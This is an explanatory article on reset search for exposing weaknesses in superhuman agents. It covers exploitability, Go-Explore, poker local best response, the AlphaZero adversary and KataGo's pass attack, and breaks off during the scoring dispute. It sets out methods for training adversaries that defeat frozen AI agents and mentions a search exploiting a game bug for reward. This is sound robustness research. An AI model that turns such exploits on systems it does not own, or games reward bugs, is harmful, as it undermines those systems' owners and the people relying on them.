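# Does repeated search from saved states expose hidden weaknesses in superhuman agents?

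## How searching from saved states works

Reset search is a method of testing programs that play games or act in simulations. The tester returns to a saved point, tries a different continuation, and repeats this until the program fails in a way that ordinary play seldom reveals. Researchers have applied versions of the method to poker, chess and Go programs, to simulated footballers and robots, and more recently to language models. In the best-known result, Go programs far stronger than any human player lost to the cyclic attack, a strategy that leads the program to build a ring-shaped group of stones and fail to detect that the opponent can capture it.

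An agent's rating or win rate averages its performance over the situations that ordinary opponents create. A high average doesn't guarantee a minimum level of play in situations that opponents rarely create, and a tester with enough retries can search for those situations.

### Agents, states and resets

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions one after another, such as a Go program or a robot arm's controller. Its *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, such as the board and the player to move in Go, or the position and speed of every joint in a robot arm. A *reset* returns the game, simulation or conversation to its start or an earlier saved state so that the tester can try another continuation.

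Many simulators contain hidden variables that no observer sees, and a saved state must include these too. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, points out that restoring such a simulator from observations alone means sampling the hidden variables from their probability distribution given the history, and that doing this exactly is often infeasible. A tester who can copy the simulator's whole internal memory doesn't need to sample them. Language models are easy to restore, at least while they only write text. According to *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), their state is the text so far, and resetting them means feeding the prompt and the partial text back in.

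The agent under test is the *victim*, and the program or person trying to make it fail is the *adversary*. Reset search depends on the victim staying frozen. Its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts, stay the same throughout, so it doesn't learn from its defeats between attempts. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a single-agent environment. When the adversary moves and the victim replies, the adversary can treat both moves as a single step to a new position. The probability of reaching a given position is the total probability that the victim's policy assigns to the replies that lead there. The victim is now part of the environment, so any method for searching an environment also searches the victim's behavior.

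If the victim always gives the same reply in the same state, a line of play that beat it once will beat it every time. If its replies vary, the tester has to repeat the line to measure how often it works. The method would fail if the victim learned between attempts, because it would no longer respond to a saved state as it did before.

### Self-play, networks and lookahead

The strongest board-game programs learned mostly by *self-play*, playing games against copies of themselves. They follow the example of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules, started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

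*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes AlphaZero's two components. One is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy output) and an estimate of the expected result (the value output). The other is *Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, which looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a *visit*, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. It favors moves that have done well so far, and also moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds that position, runs the network on it, and uses the value estimate to update the average for each move along the path. After a set number of visits, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. More visits allow more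 lookahead and usually lead to stronger play.

During training, the program plays against itself using this search. The training procedure then shifts the network's move probabilities slightly toward the moves the search selected, and its value estimates toward the actual results of the games. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better games for further training.

An adversary can exploit weaknesses in both the program's training and its lookahead. The network trains on positions reached in games between copies of itself, so it gets little practice in positions that both copies avoid. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions the related danger that an agent trained against its current self can overfit to that opponent. The lookahead has a similar bias because it uses the program's own policy to model the opponent. If the adversary plays moves that the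 network rates as very unlikely, the game may follow a branch that the search has barely explored. An adversary with *gray-box access*, which means it can run the victim's network on any input but can't see its weights, can avoid this bias by using that network to model the victim in its own lookahead.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The full board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 points. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and takes it off the board. Most rule sets forbid a player to fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate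 empty points is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

A player may also *pass* instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones and the empty points that only its stones border. Before this count, human players usually remove the stones they agree are dead, meaning that the opponent could capture them if play continued. The rules common in computer Go don't include this step, and every stone still on the board counts as alive, so a program that passes too early can lose a game that a human referee would award to it.

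Those rules also include *superko*, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Under superko, a move's legality depends on all earlier positions as well as the current one, so a saved state has to include the game's history. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) shows how much the rule can affect the result. On a board of 4 by 7 points, Black can win all 28 points under the simpler traditional rule against repetition, but only 12 under superko.

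### Exploitability

A tester would like to know how badly a victim can do against the opponent that suits it worst. Game theorists have a measure for this. Write v(π, σ) for the average result that policy π gets against an opponent playing σ. The *best response* to π, written b(π), is the opponent that makes this result as low as possible. The *value of the game*, v*, is the result that a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. The *exploitability* of π is then

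v* − v(π, b(π)),

the distance by which the policy falls short of perfect play when it meets its worst opponent. It is zero for a perfect player and positive for all others.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability differs from an average record. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, then v* is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, so no number of games against such opponents would reveal the weakness. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the time, ties a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of the time. The player's average result is then −1/4, so the exploitability is 1/4.

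The same game is the standard example of *non-transitivity*: A beats B, B beats C, and yet C beats A. Where results run in circles like this, a ranking by head-to-head play can mislead. The best response to a champion may be a poor player in general, and beating the champion does not make it the new champion. (The cyclic attack takes its name from the ring of stones, and has nothing to do with circles of this kind.)

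Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, because finding the exact best response requires going through the entire tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues consider this barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and Go has about 10<sup>170</sup>. The result of perfect play on a full-size board is also unknown. Kharma and Schintke's solver finds perfect play on a 5 by 5 board in 16 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the previous best program, but it has no results for boards larger than 30 points, and a tournament board has 361. Under the superko rule, even single-row boards of 19 to 30 points are unsolved.

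A tester can find some opponent that does well against the victim. Any opponent gives a lower bound on how much the victim can be exploited, because the best response does at least as well. If the search finds nothing, the victim may be sound or the search may have been poor.

Timbers and colleagues use chess to illustrate a further weakness of exploitability as a measure in games that end in a plain win or loss. A strong program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. The researchers suggest looking at how hard the winning strategy is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. The amount of search needed then becomes part of the finding, and resets directly affect that amount.

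### Four uses of a reset

The word "reset" covers four practices that differ in what they demand of the tester and in what a success proves.

*Replaying* means playing the same frozen victim again from the start of the game. It requires only the ability to play the victim repeatedly, without access to its internals or saved positions. The adversary benefits because it can learn between games while the victim cannot.

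*Branching* happens inside a lookahead tree. Partway through a game, the adversary tries many continuations from the current position, using the victim's network or a substitute to predict the replies, and then plays one move for real. MCTS branches at every visit to a node. The adversary uses the branches to choose its current move and keeps few or none of them for later games.

*Returning to an archive* means storing distinct states from many attempts, keeping them after each game ends, and restarting from any of them, including states found hours earlier on a route the search has since dropped.

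*Editing* means changing a saved state before restarting, for example by adding a stone, moving a footballer, or rewriting a line of a conversation. It takes the tester straight to situations that might otherwise need long and lucky play. But an edited state may be *unreachable*, meaning no opponent could bring it about by legal play against this victim. A failure in an unreachable state is still an error in the victim's judgment, but it does not yet give anyone a way to win.

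### What saved progress is worth

Suppose a victim fails only after five particular events happen in order, and an adversary playing at random triggers each one with probability 1/10. An attempt from the start then succeeds with probability (1/10)^5, or 1 in 100,000, so the adversary needs about 100,000 attempts on average. A tester who stopped after 50 attempts would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing the failure.

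If the adversary saves the state after each successful step and restarts from there, it doesn't have to repeat earlier steps. Each of the five steps then takes ten attempts on average, for a total of about 50. In general, if there are N steps and each succeeds with probability p, saving reduces the average number of attempts from 1/p<sup>N</sup> to N/p, so the number grows linearly with N instead of exponentially.

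Most of this gain comes from remembering how to return to a position rather than from saving the state itself. Against a victim that always replies in the same way, the adversary could record its moves and replay them to reach the same position. Finding the five-step failure would then take about 150 steps, including the replayed ones, compared with 50 using saved states and about 111,000 when starting over each time without any memory. The saved state becomes necessary when the victim or the game behaves randomly and the same moves no longer lead to the same position.

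The example has a real counterpart in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a series of chambers for keys and treasure while avoiding traps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, divide the route to the first key into five parts: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull, and up a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each part, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough and trained an agent backward from its end. The agent began right in front of the key. Once it could reliably jump to the key, they moved its starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until it was playing from the beginning.

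They checked the arithmetic on a toy problem, the "blind cliff walk", in which one of two actions leads forward and the other over the edge. The time to learn a walk of N steps grew exponentially, on the order of 2<sup>N</sup>, when every attempt started at the beginning, but only with the square of N when attempts started from saved states. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post on the same work, gives the second growth rate as linear. The two rates would be consistent if the post counts attempts and the squared figure counts steps. On Montezuma’s Revenge itself, their agent scored 74,500, a record at the time, after two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors.

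This calculation assumes that the adversary knows when it has taken a step toward the failure. If it can't tell that the second of five steps is progress, it has no reason to save that state over any other, and the number of attempts needed climbs back toward 100,000. Salimans and Chen had a demonstration to show which states led toward the goal. They describe themselves as novices at the game, and they recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them reverse time and correct their mistakes, so a person had already done the search, using resets.

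The marking need not be exact, though. Suppose the adversary saves 20 states at each stage, only one of which can lead to the failure, and picks among them at random. Each stage now takes about 200 attempts and the whole failure about 1,000, still a hundredth of the original number. The advantage disappears only when the useless states outnumber the useful one by about 2,000 to 1. A rough measure of progress is therefore enough, provided that it does not discard the useful states. This condition is hard to meet with a strong victim, because the obvious guide to progress in a board game is the victim's own estimate of who is winning, and that estimate is wrong where the victim has a hidden weakness.

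### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, needs no demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, designed it for games in which rewards are rare or point the wrong way, and the rough sense of progress that it uses is simple novelty. The algorithm keeps an archive, which at first holds only the starting state, and repeats a loop:

1. Select a state from the archive. The choice is random but weighted toward states that the search has seldom visited or that recently led to something new. No state's weight ever falls to zero.
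2. Return to that state without any experimenting on the way. In a simulator this means loading the saved memory. Replaying the stored actions would also work, but loading cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.
3. Explore from there. On the Atari games this meant 100 random actions, with a 95 percent chance at each one of repeating the action before. No neural network takes part.
4. Group the states encountered into *cells*, so that near-identical ones count as the same. The simplest version shrinks the screen to a gray picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Two screens that give the same small picture belong to the same cell.
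5. Update the archive. A new cell goes in, together with the path to it, the saved memory, the score and the length of the path. For a known cell, the algorithm replaces the old entry if the new path scored higher, or scored the same in fewer steps.

The design addresses two faults that the Uber group saw in earlier methods, which mostly relied on *intrinsic motivation*, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The first fault is *detachment*. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, wander by chance into the east one, and explore that until nothing in it is new. The path back into the west maze is no longer new either, so the agent gets no bonus for returning to where it left off, and it has probably forgotten the way. An archive prevents this by saving the states from which the agent could continue exploring. The second fault is *derailment*.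 An agent that makes random experiments while trying to return to a promising state will usually go off course before it arrives, and this is more likely the longer and more delicate the route. The design avoids this by having the agent return to the state first and only then explore.

The method's performance depends heavily on how cells are defined. If they are too fine, the archive fills with copies of the same situation, and if they are too coarse, real discoveries fall into existing cells and aren't recorded as new. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the version that used shrunken screens as cells averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same test conditions and 4,753 for an average human. Defining cells by the features that matter in this game (the room, the character's position,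 the level and the keys in hand) raised the average to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Both averages are from neural networks that the researchers trained afterward, with a version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, to follow the discovered routes under random disturbances.

Access to saved states alone does not explain these results. Classical tree search also branches freely inside the game's emulator, but it scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many possible continuations to search, as Ecoffet and colleagues report in the 2019 paper. One variant of Go-Explore never loads a saved state and instead trains a network to return to the chosen cell. With the game-specific cells, it averaged 97,728 points. That is far below the 1.7 million of the version that loads states, though the two differ in more than the reset, and it is still far above every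 result before Go-Explore. The archive and the practice of returning to a cell before exploring therefore account for a good part of the results, and loading saved states let them run with little computation.

A test with a simulated robot arm shows this more clearly. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames of training. The 2021 team also ran an intrinsic-motivation method that used the same cells as Go-Explore. It also found no reward, never learned to grasp the object reliably, and discovered only a fraction of the cells, despite having 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found ways to fill all four shelves, and the networks trained on its routes succeeded in 99 percent of trials. Because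 Go-Explore and the intrinsic-motivation method had the same description of the state, that description cannot explain the difference in their results.

All of these experiments searched an environment for reward rather than an agent for flaws. The 2019 experiments accidentally found a bug in the game. A certain sequence of actions keeps the character in the treasure room indefinitely, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level, 51 got their best score from this bug, and the researchers filtered those routes out before training. A search for high reward will find errors in whatever produces the reward. The same loop tests a victim agent when the frozen victim is part of the environment and its failure is the reward. Researchers have since adapted this loop to language models.

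### What theorists have proved about resets

Theorists of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, ask how many trial runs a learner needs under different kinds of access to its environment. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines these kinds of access. In ordinary online learning, every run begins at the start, as in replaying. With a *local simulator*, the learner can also restart from any state it has already visited, which covers branching and archives. With a *generative model*, the learner can query any state, visited or not, which corresponds to free editing. In the *μ-reset* setting, the learner can begin runs from a given distribution of starting states, called μ.

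Stronger access can exponentially reduce the number of runs a learner needs. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves this for a class of problems in which the true value of each action is a linear function of known features. Online learners need exponentially many runs on these problems, while learners with a generative model do not. In problems small enough to list every state, the paper notes, the known bounds are nearly equal with and without such access. For local simulators, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin prove in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a modest number of runs is enough under two conditions. A single distribution of states must roughly cover everything that any policy can reach, and the learner's set of candidate value functions must include the correct one. Earlier online methods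 needed much stronger assumptions. The 2024 paper also describes the problem shown by the arithmetic above as a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a learner has to explore to find out which states are worth revisiting, but has to know which states are worth revisiting to explore well.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the condition about value functions is important. Without anything that scores states, a learner with only a list of candidate policies cannot in general learn efficiently, even if it has a local simulator and the best policy is on the list. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) constructs problems in which the starting distribution μ covers every reachable state to within a factor of four, but the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the length of the task. A stricter kind of coverage reduces the exponent to about the square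 root of the length, which means far fewer runs, though still exponentially many. The construction works like a combination lock. Only one exact sequence of actions from the start earns any reward, and the learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell whether its first actions were right. For learners that have both kinds of reset, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient on a family of problems that includes all their own counterexamples, provided that the starting states meet the stricter kind of coverage.

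These theorems concern worst-case problems and learners who want a nearly optimal policy, whereas a tester may need only one clear failure. The combination lock is still a warning to testers, because even the first success is out of reach from the start. How closely a real victim resembles the lock depends on whether its weaknesses show any sign before the final step, which only experiments can settle.

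## Poker programs and an AlphaZero copy: learning a best response

An adversary that looked only one action ahead won large sums from some of the best poker programs. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player may bet any number of chips up to their whole stack. It has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. Researchers had to rank programs by playing them against each other, chiefly in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the leading entries finished close together.

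### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced *local best response*, a cheap way to put a lower bound on a poker program's exploitability. It requires an unusual kind of access. At any point in a hand, the adversary can ask how likely the victim would be to take each action with any of the 1,326 pairs of cards it might be holding. This is a form of editing, since the bets and shared cards stay the same and only the victim's private cards change. The adversary never returns to a saved state. It plays ordinary hands from the deal, as follows:

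1. At the deal, it treats every pair of cards that the victim could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and because the adversary knows the victim's policy, the result is exact.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning if all betting stopped there, by running through every way of dealing the remaining shared cards.
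4. It works out what each possible action is worth on the assumption that nobody bets again afterward, and takes the best one.

Write P for the chips in the pot, c for the amount needed to call (match the last bet), and w for the chance of winning. Folding is worth zero. Calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c.

If the adversary raises by a, the victim folds with some probability f. When the victim stays in, it tends to hold better cards, so the adversary's chance of winning changes to a new value, w′. The raise is worth

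fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and the adversary wins 40 percent of the time. Checking (passing the turn without betting) is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold half the time, and the adversary wins 30 percent of the hands where the victim calls, the bet is worth 5 + ½(6 − 7) = 4.5 chips. The adversary therefore bets, even though its hand will probably lose if the victim calls.

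The adversary's average winnings over many hands estimate exploitability. Because the adversary plays legal poker, this estimate is a lower bound, apart from luck in the sample.

Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that came second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two older entries from the University of Alberta, both called Hyperborean. The winner's developers couldn't take part before the paper's deadline. The table shows how much each program lost per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand).

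| What the adversary could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, in every round | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Use 56 bet sizes, in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Use 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

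A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. With 97.5 percent confidence, every program tested was exploitable for more than 3,180, over four times as much. In the competition, the matches among the top three programs all ended with margins below 24. Slumbot beat Act1 there, but Act1 lost less to the local best response.

The programs' main weakness came from grouping similar hands together to simplify poker. Their developers compute a near-optimal strategy for the smaller game and then use it in the real one. The adversary works with the exact cards, so it can profit from differences that the grouping hides. Unfamiliar bet sizes mattered less. When the adversary used only bets from the 2014 Hyperborean's simplified game, it won 4,789, slightly more than with all 56 sizes.

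The bottom two rows of the table show how much the outcome depended on which actions the testers allowed. Against Slumbot, making the adversary check or call through the first two rounds raised its winnings from 763 to 3,763. Local best response is greedy, and without this restriction it bets heavily before the victim's actions have revealed much. Lisý and Bowling saw the same fault against a victim that always calls. The best response to that victim is to wait for the last card and bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bet everything as soon as its chance passed one half, and earned 34. When the researchers let it bet only in the last round, it earned the full 50.

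One of their tests shows that a search can miss a large weakness. They built a program that distinguished every hand but whose model of the game included only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot, and bet everything. When the local best response was limited to the same actions, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a full best response would have won 90. When it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The first result alone would have given a tester no sign that the program could lose more than two big blinds per hand.

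### Replacing the poker rules with a trained network

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb, that nobody bets again, which makes sense only in poker. The approximate best response of Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind replaces this rule with a neural network and the single step of lookahead with a form of MCTS, so it can be used in other games. To choose a move, the adversary repeats the following simulation many times:

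1. If the game has hidden information, draw the victim's private cards at random from their exact distribution given its actions so far. In chess and Go there is nothing to draw.
2. Move down the search tree from the current position. At the adversary's turns, choose the move by the usual MCTS rule. At the victim's turns, take the move from the victim's own policy.
3. Evaluate the position reached with the adversary's network, or with the actual result if the game has ended, and update the tree as in ordinary MCTS.

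The adversary's network learns from its games as AlphaZero's does, except that the adversary plays against the fixed victim instead of a copy of itself. The main change from ordinary MCTS is that the search tree uses the victim's real policy, so the adversary can plan for replies that a sound player would never make.

The resulting measure is the mean of the adversary's average results in the two seats. In a zero-sum game, the values of perfect play in the two seats add up to zero, so the measure works for Go even though nobody knows those values. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins a share q of its games, playing each color in half of them, averages 2q − 1. A win rate of 90 percent therefore means that exploitability is at least 0.8, where the maximum is 1. A win rate below 50 percent gives a negative number, which is uninformative because exploitability is never below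 zero.

As in poker, the measure is only a lower bound, because the trained adversary may fall short of the best response. The method can therefore use approximations of the victim's policy, which may weaken the adversary but leave the bound valid. If the policy is slow to run, the adversary can search with a trained imitation of it. If only the victim's moves are visible, and not their probabilities, the adversary can estimate the probabilities by querying the victim repeatedly.

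### Checks against exact answers

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on games where they could compute the correct answer, namely small card games and cut-down maps of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive. The adversary played against flawed strategies that a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm had produced in ten rounds of computation, and it recovered 94.9 to 99.9 percent of the exact value. In limit hold'em, a smaller form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a victim that acts at random can be exploited for 8,800 thousandths of a big blind by their measure before halving. The trained adversary found 7,960 of this, and the local best response found 5,690.

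Another pair of victims plays Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. A player who always folds has an exploitability of 1 and a partly computed equilibrium strategy has 1.01, so their worst cases are almost equally bad. But the adversary took much longer to learn to beat the second, a difference that appears only in the training curve.

The method did less well against a strong program in a large game. It won 1,259 per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. The local best response had won less than that when it was free to bet in every round, but it won 4,020, more than three times as much, when Lisý and Bowling made it wait before betting. The trained adversary had no such restriction, so the setups differ. Even so, its score was far below what a worst-case opponent could win from Slumbot, and no one could have known this from its results alone.

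### Go: a flaw in judging the end of the game

In an earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues described a flaw in how an AlphaZero agent evaluated passes at the end of Go games. Computer rules count every stone left on the board as alive, so an agent that misjudges a pass can lose a game it would have won by playing on.

Such an error probably comes from self-play training. Two copies of one agent end their games in similar ways, so the value network can learn that a board that looks won is won, and self-play will seldom contradict this. An opponent that plays differently can reach endings where this rule fails. The network has no separate way to detect that a position is unfamiliar, so its estimate can be confident and wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) give the same explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* for a similar pass attack on KataGo, another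 Go program. Lookahead can reduce the error because a line that reaches the end of the game receives its true score instead of the network's estimate.

### Go: the results published in 2022

For the version published in 2022, Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents, which differed in how their value networks learned. Wang and colleagues estimate that the weaker agent, with 800 search visits per move, plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. Generating the self-play games to train these agents took 4,000 of Google's specialized AI chips. The adversary used about 128 chips of a newer type to generate its games, and it trained for an eighth as many steps as the original AlphaZero.

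When trained directly against the victims at 800 visits, the adversary won roughly 20 percent of its games against the weaker agent and 40 percent against the stronger. The researchers concluded that the stronger agent was more exploitable, even though it had won about 77 percent of its games against the weaker one. The adversary's win rates do not establish this. Both are below one half, so neither gives a useful lower bound on exploitability, and the gap between them could reflect how easily this adversary learned against each victim.

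The researchers then used a *curriculum*, a series of gradually harder opponents. The adversary first trained against a victim that used one visit per move, then kept what it had learned and moved on to victims with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. The published text reports results "around 90%" but does not specify the search budget for that number. Wang and colleagues give more precise figures, citing the paper's graph for a win rate of 90 percent against the agent without search and 65 percent at 800 visits. By the formula above, a 65 percent win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.3.

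The curriculum let the adversary build its skill in stages, much as saved states let a search start partway through a game, so it didn't have to find the whole winning strategy at once. In its search tree, the adversary predicted the victim's replies from the victim's raw network, without lookahead, so its predictions probably grew less accurate as the real victim searched more. Some of the fall from 90 to 65 percent may come from this mismatch rather than from sounder play by the victim. The 2022 paper doesn't describe how the adversary won, so it is unclear whether these victims misjudged the end of the game or had some other flaw.

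### Chess: a shortfall in the search

In the published paper, Timbers and colleagues test the method in chess only against an opponent that moves at random. They assume that a perfect adversary would win every game against this opponent. Their trained adversary achieved 90 percent of that maximum in chess and 100 percent in Go. A player that moves at random has no real defense, so the missing 10 percent reflects a limit of the search rather than the victim's strength.

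A strong chess program would be a much harder target, and a search that found no flaw in it would not show that it had none. An adversary that starts out playing badly may lose every game. As with the combination lock, it would then have no way to learn which attempts came closest to winning, and so could miss a flaw that exists.

The Go experiments show that the outcome can depend heavily on the search. At 800 visits, the curriculum turned an adversary that won fewer than half its games into one that won most of them. Chess may offer fewer easy targets because it has no final territory count for an agent to misjudge. The 2022 paper includes no chess test against an AlphaZero agent, so it doesn't show whether a curriculum would find a weakness there too.

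## KataGo: how the pass and cyclic attacks were found

Anyone can download KataGo and the networks saved throughout its training, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero copy is private, so outsiders can't study how it lost. David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many Go players use it to practice and to analyze their games. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They estimate that its network alone, without lookahead, plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that the full program surpasses every human beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 points above that of the top-ranked human, who would be expected to win about 3 games in 100 against it.

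The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it also had gray-box access to KataGo's network. An adversary that trained for longer than KataGo might win just by being the better player, so the researchers tracked training compute as well as win rate and looked for non-transitive results. They found that both final adversaries beat KataGo but lost to a team member who is a novice at Go. The cyclic adversary also played the public for a month on the Go server KGS, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

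### Training against a frozen victim

The training method, which the researchers call *victim-play*, closely resembles the approximate best response of Timbers and colleagues. The adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's lookahead, called *adversarial MCTS*, has two versions. In the sampling version, each visit works as follows:

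1. Where the adversary is to move, the search follows the move c with the highest value of V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)). Here V(c) is the average value estimate found so far below that move, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives it, S(c) and S are the sizes of the search tree below the move and below the current position, and α sets how much the search explores.
2. Where KataGo is to move, the search draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives.
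3. The search then updates the tree as in ordinary MCTS, except that the sizes and averages leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

The sampling version models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without lookahead, but it underestimates a KataGo that searches. The recursive version corrects this by running a full MCTS for KataGo at every position in the tree where KataGo is to move. If KataGo uses 1,000 visits, the adversary's search then takes about 1,000 times as much compute. The researchers trained with the sampling version and used the recursive one mainly to measure how much the simpler model reduces the adversary's performance.

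The adversary's network started with random weights. Gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and the researchers also expected a random start to make training more likely to find weaknesses than to produce another strong Go player. The network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's strongest rated network, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

A random network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, which leaves it little to learn from. KataGo's training method helps somewhat, because the network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point, and it can learn these even from lost games. A curriculum helped most, and the adversary that found the cyclic attack went through 28 stages of it. It began against a small, early KataGo network without search, worked through ten later networks, and then faced the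 strongest one as that network's search increased in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits. It advanced to the next stage when its win rate passed 50 percent, or 75 percent once the victim was using search.

### Whole games and temporary branches

The adversary relied on two of the four uses of a reset, replaying and branching. It played whole games from the start. At each of its turns, it branched from the current position inside its search tree, using 600 visits per turn, or about 100,000 over a 350-move game.

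The adversary never started a game from a saved position. Its training program stored positions from finished games, but only as examples for the network to learn from. Wang and colleagues also turned off game forking, an option in KataGo's ordinary training that starts some games from a branch of an earlier game. Progress carried over between games only in the adversary's weights. The experiment therefore shows what a learner can find with repeated games, a model of the victim and a curriculum, but it doesn't test whether returning to promising positions would have found the same weaknesses sooner.

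### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days of computing on one V100, a data-center graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary's training used 0.13 percent as much computing.

The adversary takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo surround the rest. It places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them, and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Under computer rules, the adversary's stones in KataGo's area count as alive, so the empty points around them border both colors and count for neither player. The corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts in full for the adversary.

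In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move before the pass, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 percent and predicted a winning margin of about 134 points. It was in fact one move away from losing, by an average of 86 points. Near the end of these games, the adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, almost exactly its true win rate. The positions were therefore not too hard for a neural network to judge, and Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's self-play had not included enough like them.

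Some crude scripts also exploited the error. A script that plays random moves near the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White against the strongest network playing without search. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a script that plays random legal moves anywhere on the board.

A small amount of search by KataGo defeats the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the trained adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent with the sampling search but was 88 percent with the recursive search. At 16 visits the recursive search won only 8 percent of games, and from 32 visits on the attack failed. These figures replace a stronger claim in the first version of the work, the 2022 workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, which reported a win rate above 80 percent against KataGo with near-superhuman search. Wu could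 not reproduce that result. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play, and the new results support his finding for any search budget that people ordinarily use.

### The dispute over scoring

Many Go players objected that the adversary was winning on a technicality. In a game between two people, the players would remove the scattered stones as dead, and KataGo would win by an enormous margin. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one critic argued that KataGo had passed because it had correctly judged that it had won. They suspected that the researchers had scored the games under different rules from those used in training.

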